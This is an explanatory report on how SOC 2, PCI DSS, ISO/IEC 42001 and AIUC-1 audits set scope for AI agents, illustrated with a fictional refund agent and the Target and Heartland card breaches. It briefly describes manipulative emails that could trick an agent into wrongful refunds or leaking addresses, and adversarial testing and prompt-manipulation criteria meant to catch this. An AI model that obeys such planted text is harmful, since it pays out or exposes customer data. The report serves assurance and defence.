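# Audit and certification scope for AI agents, and the risks it leaves out

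## What an audit scope is, and what an AI agent is made of

In an audit, an outside party compares part of an organization with a written set of requirements and reports a conclusion. The audit's scope is the systems, processes and people that the auditor examines, and the period covered. Firms were buying audits of their computer security long before AI agents existed, often because customers or card companies asked for them, and a firm that uses an agent can turn to the same schemes. An agent is a program in which an AI model decides what to do next and other software does it. The schemes fit agents awkwardly because the model and much of the other software, such as a mail system or a payment service, may belong to somebody else. An audit of "the agent" can cover all of this or very little of it, depending on its scope.

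### How an audit reaches a conclusion

An auditor compares an organization's controls, which are the things it does to meet a set of requirements, against those requirements, called criteria. The auditor collects evidence about the controls and states a conclusion. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is an example. METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people that assesses AI models for catastrophic risks, and the audit covered the platform it uses to run its tests. The criteria came from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. As one of its controls, METR gives employees only the access their jobs need and reviews those permissions every quarter. The auditing firm, Insight Assurance, concluded that METR had described its platform in the way the AICPA requires and had designed its controls suitably. It gave "reasonable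 assurance" of this, which is less than a guarantee because people make mistakes and sometimes get around controls.

Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), an assessor gathers evidence by examining documents, configuration files and logs, watching people and systems at work, and interviewing staff. Where there are hundreds of similar items, such as servers, the assessor may test a sample. The Council requires the assessor to choose the sample from the complete population, without influence from the firm, and to choose a different one at each assessment. But the population includes only items in scope, so the sample can't include a server outside the scope.

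METR's scope covers the production platform, the pipelines that deliver software to it, the handling of secrets such as passwords and keys, and the alerting. It excludes developer sandboxes and non-production accounts. Those may be just as well protected, but the auditor's conclusion doesn't cover them. The PCI Security Standards Council says a company must treat any of its networks that are out of scope as untrusted, in the same class as the internet, even if its own engineers trust them completely, because no assessor has verified that they have any security controls.

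A single piece of evidence can also be sound but incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) discusses a provider of verification services that took digital fingerprints of the content at 3,413 public web addresses. The provider had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the content; in 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A fingerprint of a cut-off page is accurate, and a witness can sign it, but it is evidence only about the beginning of the page. The paper proposes that every record an audit relies on should state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the observer excluded and why. Without that statement, a record may not support any conclusion beyond what the observer saw because, in the paper's words, "unknown scope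 is not coverage". The figures come from one provider's own measurements, so they are weak evidence of how common the fault is, but the rule doesn't depend on its frequency.

### Three audit schemes

Card companies require firms that handle payment-card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Version 4.0.1, from June 2024, was still current in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), written for a consultation in June and July 2026. An assessment covers the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data, the systems with unrestricted connections to them, and anything else that could affect the data's security, such as a login server. A firm can keep a system out of scope by segmentation, which means separating networks or systems so that even an attacker who takes over the excluded system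 cannot endanger the card data. A Qualified Security Assessor, from a company under agreement with the Council, often carries out a full assessment, while some merchants assess themselves by questionnaire. The Council expects a service provider to give its customers an Attestation of Compliance on request. Customers may also ask for the relevant parts of the Report on Compliance, a much fuller record of the assessment, in which the provider may black out confidential passages.

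SOC 2 is an examination, under AICPA rules, of a service firm's controls over security and related matters. The auditor, an independent firm of certified public accountants, examines management's description of the system and the controls listed in it. Management prepares the description using AICPA's *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025), and the auditor evaluates it against the same criteria. The controls fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Management selects which categories apply, and METR's report covers only security. The result is an attestation report, which arc42's *SOC 2* points out is not a certificate. The customer receives the description, management's written assertion that the description and controls are as they should be, and the auditor's opinion on both. AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for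 Cybersecurity Examinations* restricts the report's use to parties who know enough about the system to understand it, including customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators.

An organization can have its system for managing AI certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) define this system as the connected elements of an organization that set policies and objectives for providing, developing or using AI, together with the processes for achieving them, so "system" here does not mean software. An accredited certification body audits the system in two stages. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes a first stage of one or two days on documents and design. The second stage typically comes four to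 twelve weeks later and spends three to nine days or more on whether the management system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year, in which auditors often look only at a sample. Before an audit, the client may tell the certification body that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show, and the body must then decide whether it can do an adequate audit without it.

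An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate states that a firm conforms to the standard. ISO/IEC require the certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability (the firm's list of the controls it applies) on which the certification is based. It must also carry a notice that it does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services. The certificate covers the firm's management of its AI systems. Those systems may well include an agent, but the firm cannot use the certificate to justify putting a mark of conformity on the agent.

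### Dates, suppliers and customers in a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 reports come in two types, which differ in the time they cover and what the auditor concludes. A Type 1 report covers a single date. In METR's Type 1 report, the auditor's opinion, signed on 16 December 2025, is that the controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report covers a period and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively during it. Discourse (2026), a company that hosts online discussion forums, has a Type 2 report for 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026, which includes the auditor's tests and their results. According to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, the period is commonly twelve months but can range from six to eighteen.

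For METR's quarterly review of employees' access, a Type 1 auditor assesses whether the review would achieve its purpose if METR carried it out. A Type 2 auditor would also look for evidence that the reviews took place during the audit period, and would report any that METR had missed. Neither opinion covers what happens after its date. Both auditors warn that controls may become inadequate as conditions change, so a Type 2 report is strong evidence about the period it covers but weaker evidence about later months.

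Most service firms rely on other firms' services, and SOC 2 gives management two ways to deal with a supplier. With a carve-out, the firm names the supplier in its description, but the auditor does not examine the supplier's controls. With the inclusive method, the auditor examines the supplier's controls along with the firm's own, which requires the supplier to cooperate. Schellman, an audit firm, says that management must disclose the supplier's services either way. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* adds that under a carve-out, the description must also name the types of controls the firm expects the supplier to have. It need not disclose the supplier's actual controls.

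METR carved out Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts its platform and provides eleven of the twelve items in METR's table of primary infrastructure. The auditor, Insight Assurance, therefore concluded that METR's controls give reasonable assurance provided that AWS also applied the controls METR assumed it would. METR reviews AWS's own audit reports at least once a year, but Insight Assurance did not examine AWS. Discourse carved out its data-center and cloud suppliers in the same way, and its auditor used nearly the same words.

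The carve-out is an option in SOC 2's rules that management chooses to use, and outsourcing does not make it inevitable, even with a supplier the size of AWS. The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which covers a firm's whole program for managing cybersecurity risk, has no such option. Management is responsible for every control in the program, including those that a third party performs, and the description must address them all.

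An audit report's conclusions also depend on customers. The controls that the report assumes the customer operates are called user-side controls, or complementary user entity controls in SOC 2. For example, a provider may have a good login system, but only the customer knows which of its employees left last week, so the report may assume that the customer closes their accounts. In the Type 2 report of ANS (2025), a British provider of managed computing services, management's assertion about its controls holds only if customers and suppliers also operated the controls that ANS assumed they would. A customer that doesn't read the list of assumptions in such a report may be relying on a control that it was supposed to operate itself.

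PCI DSS has no identical term, but it splits the work similarly. For example, the PCI Security Standards Council says a cloud provider should specify which internet addresses it scans for vulnerabilities and which ones its customers must scan.

### An agent as a chain of calls

In this report, an agent is an AI system that plans steps and carries them out by calling tools, with limited human approval. The line between agents and other software is not sharp, and Ghanem and Al-Bander treat it as a matter of degree. They apply their audit method wherever a system "holds credentials, invokes tools and acts between human reviews". They contrast a procurement agent, which reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without approval between steps, with a classifier that scores an application for a human to decide. They say the classifier needs only a conventional audit of the model.

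A tool is anything an agent can call to read or change something, such as a database lookup or a payment function. A connector is the software that links the agent to another system. An access token is a stored credential that lets one program act in another system on a user's or firm's behalf. The example below uses a fictional company to show how these fit together.

A shop has a support agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds up to $200. A customer writes that a $60 parcel never arrived. The inbox reader passes the email to the agent application, which is the shop's own program. The application adds its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and any notes about this customer from the memory store, then sends everything to the hosted model. The model can only return text and cannot act by itself. When a step is needed, the text is a request in a fixed format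 that names a tool and the values to give it, and the application carries out the request.

Here the model first outputs a request for the customer's order, which the application fetches from the database. The model then outputs a request for the parcel's location. The shipping carrier's connector takes an access token from the token store and sends it to the carrier's computers, which check that the token is valid and permits the lookup but cannot check whether the lookup is sensible. The application adds the carrier's answer, "lost in transit", to the bundle and sends everything to the model again. The model next outputs a request for a $60 refund, and after that a request for an email telling the customer about it.

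Each result becomes part of what the model reads before it chooses the next step. This is the main difference from an ordinary program, whose developers decide the order of steps in advance. The shop's developers chose the list of tools, but which ones the agent uses, and in what order, depends on the customer's email and on what the tools return. For a question about a product, the agent might run two web searches and never contact the carrier.

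The shop's arrangement has twelve components. Its management has drafted a first audit scope that lists four of them.

| Component | What it does | Who runs it | In the first scope? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent application | Sends material to the model and carries out its requests | The shop | Yes |
| Hosted model | Chooses the next step | A model provider | No |
| Customer database | Holds customers' details and orders | The shop | Yes |
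| Refund interface | Pays refunds up to $200 | The shop | Yes |
| Inbox reader | Brings in customers' emails | The shop | No |
| Email sender | Sends the agent's replies | The shop | No |
| Web search | Returns text from public web pages | A search provider | No |
| Shipping carrier's connector | Looks up parcels | The carrier | No |
| Memory store | Keeps notes from earlier conversations | The shop | No |
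| Token store | Keeps the agent's access tokens | The shop | Yes |
| Bookkeeping vendor's agent | Enters refunds in the accounts | The vendor | No |
| Dashboard | Receives daily totals and nothing else | The shop | No |

The list is reasonable because it covers the customer data, the money and the credentials, and the shop runs all four components itself, so an auditor could examine them without another company's permission. But the agent used nine components to handle the lost parcel, and five of those (the inbox reader, the memory store, the hosted model, the carrier's connector and the email sender) are outside the scope. An auditor could test every control on the four listed components and correctly conclude that they all work. The $60 would still have gone out, because of a sentence from the carrier and a choice by the model that the auditor would not have examined.

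## How firms choose what is audited, and how to read the certificate

The shop's management drafted its four-component scope on its own. Under SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, management decides what the audit covers, describes it and names what it leaves out, and then an auditor examines the result. The auditor can object to a scope that management has described wrongly, but has much less power over one that is accurately described but narrow. PCI DSS gives management less freedom, because its rules largely determine which systems are in scope.

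### Management chooses the unit

An audit can cover a whole organization, one service or a single agent. METR chose to have its platform for testing AI models audited. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists two products as in scope. CFO Dive reported that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG obtained a certificate for one internal agent.

Customers do not always learn more from an audit of a larger unit. Suppose the shop's customers want to know whether a stranger could trick the support agent into revealing a home address. An audit of the whole company would also cover the warehouse, the payroll and all the staff accounts, and an auditor who sampled all of these might spend very little time on the agent. An audit of the agent alone would address the question more directly. But management could define "the agent" as the four components on its list, leaving out the inbox reader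 through which the stranger's message arrives.

For SOC 2, management sets out its choice of what is audited in the system description. According to Insight Assurance's letter to METR, METR was responsible for the completeness and accuracy of that description, selecting the criteria, stating the controls and identifying the risks that the controls had to address.

The description also sets out the firm's promises about its service, called service commitments. The auditor judges the controls by whether they would achieve these commitments, so the firm's choice of commitments affects what the audit covers. METR's principal commitments concern access, intrusion detection, vulnerability scans and penetration tests, incident handling, encryption, and the retention and disposal of data. The shop might make similar promises, for example that only authorized people and programs can use the refund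 interface. An auditor could find that the shop kept this promise even if the agent, an authorized program, had refunded customers who were owed nothing. SOC 2's processing integrity category covers whether refunds are correct, but the shop might not select it.

Management also states what it excludes from the audit. METR names some exclusions, such as its developer sandboxes, but it also excludes anything that supports the platform only "indirectly", without listing what that covers. It is hard to tell where direct support ends. METR's table of primary software includes Slack, for internal communications, and Checkr, for background checks on staff, though another firm might have called both indirect.

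### What an auditor can challenge

The AICPA's description criteria, which a SOC 2 auditor uses to check the description, cover nine matters:

- the services the firm provides
- its principal commitments and requirements
- the system's components, meaning infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data
- significant incidents
- the applicable criteria and the controls that address them
- user-side controls
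- suppliers
- any criteria that do not apply, with the reasons
- significant changes during the period

If management's description omits something the criteria call for, the auditor can ask for a correction. If management refuses, the auditor can qualify the opinion, which means stating in it where the description falls short.

Suppose the shop described its service as answering customers' emails and paying refunds. An auditor could object that the inbox reader and the email sender are missing. The shop runs both, so it can't carve them out as suppliers. The auditor could also ask why the description doesn't mention the model provider, since the model chooses every refund. Management could add the missing components, or it could redefine the service as "holding customer records and paying refunds on instruction", which the four components match quite well. The auditor would then examine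 a narrower service than the one customers use, and might find nothing wrong with the description. An auditor who thought the result misleading could turn down the work, but management could then look for another auditor.

A description can also meet the criteria and still omit what a particular customer cares about. Insight Assurance warns in its letter that management writes the description for the common needs of a broad range of readers, so it may not include everything an individual reader considers important. The criteria are also older than most AI agents. The AICPA issued them in 2018, and its 2022 revision, which METR's auditor used, changed only the guidance on applying them (EY, 2022).

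Under clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, an organization must determine the boundaries of its AI management system and document the scope. In doing so, it must consider the internal and external issues identified under clause 4.1 and the requirements of interested parties, such as customers and regulators, under clause 4.2. An auditor can therefore compare the scope with the firm's own analysis. If the shop had written that wrongly refused refunds were its customers' main concern but left the support agent out of scope, the auditor could ask why and record a nonconformity if the shop had no good answer. But clause 4.3 does not list AI systems that every firm must include, so a company with ten AI systems could seek certification for its management of one.

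Certification bodies have some authority over scope. ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certification bodies. Under the general standard, the certification body sets the scope of each audit after discussing it with the client. The certificate must state the activities, products or services it covers without being misleading or ambiguous. If part of the client's system persistently or seriously fails the requirements, the certification body must reduce the certificate's scope to exclude that part. This keeps the certificate accurate, but it can remove the parts with the worst controls from the scope. A customer may notice the change by comparing this year's certificate with last year's, but not by checking only that a certificate exists.

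The auditor can also use the statement of applicability to question what a firm has left out. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls, and the firm must justify leaving out any of them. Some concern suppliers, and a firm that rents its model from a provider would have trouble explaining why those do not apply. The certificate does not reproduce the statement, so customers have to ask for the statement to find out which controls were left out.

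### Incentives to keep the scope small

A wider scope costs more, because the auditor has more to examine and the firm has more evidence to collect. Certification bodies usually base the length of a management-system audit partly on the number of people working within its scope. Tamura gives a range of three to nine days or more for the second stage of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

A wider scope also gives the auditor more chances to find failures. If the shop added its memory store to a twelve-month Type 2 examination, it would have to keep a year of records for another set of controls, any of which might fail. If it added the shipping carrier by the inclusive method, it would need the carrier's cooperation, which a small customer may not get.

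The commercial value of a report does not grow in proportion to its scope. A buyer who asks only "Do you have a SOC 2 report?" gets the same answer whether the report covers four components or twelve. Firms also announce certificates in broader terms than the certificates support. KPMG wrote that certification had placed it among "organizations with AI-native operations certified against the AIUC-1 standard". AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). KPMG's certificate covers one tool, aIQ Capture, a voice agent that interviews the firm's own professionals and turns what they know into material for possible use in client work. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, described the certification, together with KPMG's entry into AIUC's consortium of security leaders, as "a signal to every enterprise". Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG was more careful,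 telling CFO Dive that the certification was evidence of rigor but did not eliminate risks.

Reusing earlier work also saves money. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, tells companies that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives them a head start on AIUC-1 because the two standards' controls overlap, particularly in governance and data security. Sensiba sells this kind of work, but the point is reasonable. A company that reuses its controls also has a reason to reuse its old audit scope, which would again leave out whatever the first audit did.

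### Microsoft's two Copilot products

Microsoft lists two services as in scope for ISO/IEC 42001: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Copilot combines language models with a customer's data, which it gets through the Microsoft Graph interface, and works alongside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams.

Microsoft's list does not include agents that customers build on Copilot, connectors to other companies' systems or features still in preview. Some may be inside the certified management system as features of Copilot, and others may be outside it. Microsoft refers readers to its service descriptions for a full list of features, but being listed there doesn't prove that an auditor looked at a feature. The certificate and audit report, which Microsoft keeps on its Service Trust Portal, are better evidence.

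Microsoft says that a customer seeking its own certification can use Microsoft's certificate in the assessment, but must hire an assessor to evaluate its own controls and Copilot setup. This division is sensible because what Copilot reveals depends heavily on the customer's file permissions. With Microsoft's Restricted SharePoint Search, a customer reviews the permissions on its SharePoint sites and then lists the sites that Copilot may access. If a customer listed a site with a salary spreadsheet that every employee could open, Copilot might quote a manager's salary to a new recruit, and Microsoft's certificate would still be accurate.

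### Certificates for a single agent

AIUC-1 certifies the agent itself. Certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and tests of the agent's behavior at least every quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). The standard draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and two catalogs of attacks on AI systems, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs. A tester could send the shop's agent a dishonest email and see whether it paid the refund. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 audits don't require such a test. The quarterly schedule also suits a product whose model may change several times a year.

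Several well-known agents have the AIUC-1 certificate. Fieldguide, which makes agents for accounting and advisory firms, already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report when it obtained AIUC-1. KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. The anonymous wiki page *AIUC-1* on ai-era.pages.dev also lists the automation company UiPath and the voice company ElevenLabs, which also contributed to the standard.

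UiPath announced that its certification had covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios. A buyer can learn little about scope from that figure. A tester could run 2,000 attacks on an agent connected to a practice mailbox and one database, and none of them would show what happens when customers connect the agent to their payment system. A buyer therefore needs to know which tools, data and model version the agent had when it was tested, and whether the quarterly tests include tools added since.

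AIUC's several roles are another reason to read its certificates closely. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies, while accredited auditors collect evidence and write the reports. A company that profits from certifying agents has a motive to be lenient, much as credit-rating agencies did when bond issuers paid for their ratings. Selling insurance gives AIUC a motive to be strict, because it would lose money if the agents it insured failed. But that motive applies only to agents whose owners buy the insurance and to losses the policy covers. If the policy is as narrow as the certificate, AIUC pays nothing for failures that fall outside both.

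### The AICPA's proposals of late 2026

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

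The two parts could complement each other well, since SOC 2 includes a written description of the system and an examination of its controls, and AIUC-1 includes tests of what the agent does. But both must cover the same system. If the shop's SOC 2 description covered four components and AIUC-1 testers attacked an agent using nine, a customer might assume that an auditor had examined the controls on all nine. Readers of a combined report should compare the agent that was tested with the system that management described.

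The AICPA is also revising SOC 2 itself. On 28 October 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, it invited comments on a draft of new Trust Services Criteria, which are used to judge a firm's controls. The draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some and add others (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). It also contains new "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data and the risks of automated decisions.

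Points of focus are considerations that help management and auditors apply a criterion. Under the current criteria, an auditor does not have to conclude that a firm has addressed each one. If that stays true, the draft will make an auditor of the shop more likely, but not certain, to ask about manipulative emails. No topic in Umesh's list is specifically about an agent's tools or access tokens, although questions about automated decisions could lead an auditor to them.

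Comments on the draft close on 15 January 2027. If approved, the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though firms could adopt them earlier. A twelve-month Type 2 period starting on 31 December 2027 would end in late December 2028, so customers of some services may not see a report under the new criteria until 2029.

A separate draft bears more directly on scope. In November 2026 the AICPA asked for comments on an update to the description criteria, as O'Bannon reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). Auditors judge a system's controls against the Trust Services Criteria, while the description criteria govern what management must disclose about the system. A requirement to name an agent's model, tools and connectors would therefore belong in the description criteria. Customers would then learn that the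 shop's agent uses the carrier's connector, though the shop still wouldn't be required to have the connector audited.

### How to read a report or certificate

A reader can work out what an audit covered from six items. A SOC 2 report includes all six, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a short document, and the reader has to ask the firm for some of them.

| What to find | In a SOC 2 report | With an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
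| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | System description | Scope statement on the certificate |
| Dates | Auditor's opinion | Dates on the certificate; ask when the last surveillance audit took place |
| Criteria | Categories named in the opinion | Statement of applicability, on request |
| Exclusions | Boundaries in the system description | Scope statement and statement of applicability |
| Carved-out suppliers | System description and opinion | Ask the firm |
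| User-side controls | List in the system description | Ask the firm |

METR's SOC 2 report is public, which is unusual, and it is useful for practising how to read a certificate. The report covers the Production Inspect Action Platform, which only METR operates. The platform includes the machines that run evaluations, the stores for logs and other data, a web viewer, and Middleman, a service that passes requests to AI models. Middleman is in scope, but the commercial models it calls belong to other companies. The report can therefore support a conclusion about how METR controls access to those models, but not about how the models behave or about METR's other systems.

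Insight Assurance signed its Type 1 opinion 137 days after the only date it covers, 1 August 2025. The opinion therefore also provides no evidence that METR met its own deadlines, such as three days to remove a departing employee's access or to apply a critical security patch. A hurried reader might mistake the report for a Type 2 report, because a sentence before the list of controls contains the words "throughout the period August 1, 2025".

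METR also discloses that after 1 August its main internal service moved from an older system, Vivaria, to Inspect Action. The audited platform included a Vivaria database. Someone reading the report in December 2026 is relying on evidence sixteen months old, and should ask how much of the audited platform METR still uses.

METR selected only the security criteria for its audit. Its most sensitive information comes from outside collaborators and includes the performance, identity or even existence of unreleased AI models. METR says it has protected this information with measures such as code names, short retention and separation of information within teams. An AI company about to give METR early access would care a great deal about these protections. The security criteria help because they cover unauthorized access, but Insight Assurance did not apply the confidentiality criteria, which specifically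 cover how a firm identifies, protects and disposes of confidential information. The company would have to ask METR about that directly.

Excluding developer sandboxes from the audit is reasonable if they contain only invented data and have no working credentials for the production platform. A reader should ask whether both conditions hold, because a collaborator's data needs the same protection wherever an engineer copies it.

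AWS is the only supplier that METR carves out, and METR assumes only two controls at AWS: physical security at the data centers and destruction of the physical equipment. Elsewhere in the description, METR gives AWS the much larger job of "designing and configuring the METR processing system architecture within AWS". METR also relies on a platform service that puts a firewall around its applications, but does not name the provider in that passage. These may be leftovers from standard wording, but a configuration mistake can expose a system as badly as an unlocked data center, so readers have reason to ask who configures the platform and whose audit covers that work.

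METR's table of primary software lists eleven suppliers or products besides AWS. They include Auth0 for logins, GitHub for source code, Datadog for monitoring, Hugging Face for models and datasets, and OpenAI, which METR describes only as an "AI tool". METR does not treat any of them as a subservice organization, the AICPA's term for a supplier whose controls a firm needs, in addition to its own, to meet its commitments.

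This may be the right judgment. An attacker who broke into Auth0, for example, might still not reach the platform, because METR lets in only users connected to its private network. But that network uses software from another supplier, Tailscale, which the table omits. The reader needs to know why METR thinks its own controls would be enough if one of these suppliers failed.

Finally, METR lists no user-side controls and states that it can meet its commitments without them. That is plausible because METR alone operates the platform. It would be surprising in a report on an agent sold to other firms, because each customer decides which mailboxes, files and payment systems to connect and who may instruct the agent.

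## Payment-card audits and the breaches that began outside them

After a large theft of card data, forensic investigators work out how the thieves got in. Some of their findings become public through court cases, hearings and the press, so outsiders can compare the thieves' route with what a PCI DSS assessor was supposed to examine. In the thefts at Heartland Payment Systems in 2008 and Target in 2013, the thieves first got in through systems that had nothing to do with card payments. Both companies had passed an assessment shortly before the thieves began taking card numbers.

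### How PCI DSS sets scope, and why firms segment

PCI DSS calls the systems that handle card data the cardholder data environment, or card environment for short. Systems that connect to it or could affect its security are also in scope. A firm may exclude its other systems only if its segmentation would keep an attacker who had taken them over out of the card environment.

Take an invented retailer with 300 tills and 2,000 office computers, and a firewall between the two.

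| System | What it does | In scope? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tills and payment servers | Handle card numbers | Yes |
| Login server | Decides who may use the payment servers | Yes |
| Update server | Installs software on the tills | Yes |
| Suppliers' billing portal | Receives invoices | No, while the firewall holds |
| Office computers | Email and documents | No, while the firewall holds |

The portal and the office computers are out of scope only because of the firewall, so a change to the firewall can bring them into scope even if they themselves don't change. If an engineer adds a rule that lets the portal send files to the update server, the portal is immediately in scope, because a thief who controlled it might be able to put malicious software on the tills.

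The standard recommends segmentation but doesn't require it. According to *Managing Network Segmentation in Payment Environments*, a Visa webinar (Sierra, Verdurmen and Chan, 2015), segmentation can make the assessment smaller and cheaper, make controls easier to maintain, and reduce risk by keeping card data in fewer places. A network without segmentation is called flat, and all of it is in scope. On a flat network, the invented retailer would have to extend its vulnerability scans, logging and penetration tests (in which hired testers try to break in) to the 2,000 office computers.

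These are good reasons to segment, but the retailer gets the cheaper assessment once its assessor accepts the firewall, even if the firewall would not stop a thief.

### Target, 2013

On 20 September 2013 the assessment firm Trustwave certified Target, one of the largest US retailers, as compliant with PCI DSS. Thieves were in Target's network less than eight weeks later. Mulligan (2014), Target's chief financial officer, gave senators the certification date in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*.

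The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) traces the breach step by step. The committee's staff wrote it from press reports and expert analyses during the investigation, so some steps are uncertain. The breach began at Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and heating contractor in Pennsylvania, whose staff logged in to Target's network to send bills, submit contracts and manage projects. At least two months before the theft of card data began, the thieves sent Fazio emails carrying malicious software and obtained its login. According to investigators, Fazio used a free anti-malware program that did not check for infections in real time.

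The login probably gave the thieves access to Ariba, Target's billing system for outside firms. By 12 November they had reached Target's internal network. The committee's staff could not establish how the thieves got from there to the tills. A former member of Target's security team thought the Ariba portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network, and outside analysts suspected that the thieves had used a default account belonging to management software.

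Journalist Brian Krebs's site, KrebsOnSecurity (2014), reported that the thieves tested their malware on a small number of Target's tills between 15 and 28 November and had it on most of the tills two days later. The malware read card numbers in each till's memory before Target's system encrypted them. It sent the numbers to other servers inside Target and, from 2 December, to computers outside. Target's detection software raised several alarms, but the security staff did not act on them. The Department of Justice alerted the company on 12 December. The thieves took about 40 million card numbers, along with contact details for up to 70 million people.

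Target's annual report said that the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant. The billing system was probably outside that portion. PCI DSS required two-factor login (a password plus a second proof, such as a code sent to a phone) for remote access to payment networks. The committee's staff wrote that the billing system was technically unrelated to the tills, and a former Target manager said that the company rarely asked small contractors for a second factor. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, defended that choice to KrebsOnSecurity (2014), saying that Target had no need to ask everyone for two factors if it thought its network was properly segmented. Fazio's own computers were even further outside the assessed portion, and Target's assessor would not normally have looked at them.

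The tills and the barrier around them were in scope, and their security was poor. Two days after announcing the breach, Target had Verizon's security consultants start attacking its network from the inside. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the confidential results, but Target would not confirm or deny that they were genuine. The consultants found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the tills. In one case they broke into a deli scale and used it to communicate with tills in a different store. They also cracked 472,308 of 547,470 internal passwords within a week.

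Verizon began three months after Trustwave had finished, so its results don't prove what the network was like in September. But Target had more than 1,800 stores, and it is hard to believe that a working barrier around all their tills disappeared in three months. More likely, it had been weak all along. According to *Breaking the Target* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2017), Target had made some attempt to segment its network using virtual local area networks (VLANs), which divide one physical network into several through settings on shared equipment. Attackers can reportedly get around VLANs quite easily.

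If Verizon's results are genuine, Target's corporate network was out of scope on paper but belonged in scope under the standard's test, because a thief who controlled it could reach the tills. An assessor could probably have discovered this by trying to reach a till from an office computer, without auditing Fazio or the billing system. The alarm software worked, but a wider audit scope would not have made anyone respond to it.

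### Heartland Payment Systems, 2008

Heartland passed card transactions between about 250,000 merchants and the card networks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of the alleged thieves, the first attack was on Heartland's corporate network, on about 26 December 2007. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) draws on a workshop that Heartland's chief executive, Bob Carr, led at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It reports that the thieves got in through a web form with code from the early 2000s. They used SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form and badly written software runs them.

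Federal judge Thompson's opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit, *In re Heartland Payment Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation*, gives a more specific entry point for the attack, the payroll manager application, which held employees' names, addresses and social security numbers but no card data. Thompson accepted the shareholders' allegations as true only to decide whether their case could go ahead, and dismissed it, but on this point the allegations fit the other two accounts.

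Heartland noticed the attack at once, and its technical staff spent much of January 2008 dealing with it. Carr later told Kaplan, in *Change of heart*, "We thought we had protected ourselves", but the thieves had left hidden software behind. By Cheney's account, they spent almost six months moving from the corporate network to the separate network that processed payments, and got past several anti-virus programs. Kaplan's dates suggest a slightly shorter period, with the theft of card numbers starting in mid-May. The thieves copied the numbers with a sniffer, a program that captures data as it crosses a network, and Heartland did not find it until January 2009. According to the indictment, they stole more than 130 million card numbers.

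Trustwave was also Heartland's assessor, and passed the company on 30 April 2008. By then, the thieves had been in the corporate network for four months, and they took their first card numbers about two weeks later.

Heartland had deliberately placed the payroll application outside its boundary, on a separate network without card data. It is unclear whether Trustwave looked at it. Heartland's yearly internal and external audits missed the flaw in the web form, either because the auditors tested the form badly or because they had no reason to test it. Carr later advised giving auditors a wide scope, since the thieves had reached the processing system through another network.

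Carr also accused Trustwave of careless work within the audit's scope. He told the Minneapolis *Star Tribune*, in *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), that the compliance report was full of "glaring errors" and that the assessors had overlooked one of Heartland's data centers. Trustwave declined to comment for the article. Carr had an obvious interest in blaming somebody else, but he also said that a proper assessment would probably not have stopped the breach, which did not help his case against Trustwave.

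The standard also had a gap. Carr (2009), in *Statement of Robert Carr*, told a Senate committee that the thieves took card data in transit while Heartland was authorizing payments, and that card-industry rules did not require encryption at that stage. An assessor could therefore have examined the whole processing network carefully and correctly passed the unencrypted traffic.

### Visa's reviews of large-merchant breaches

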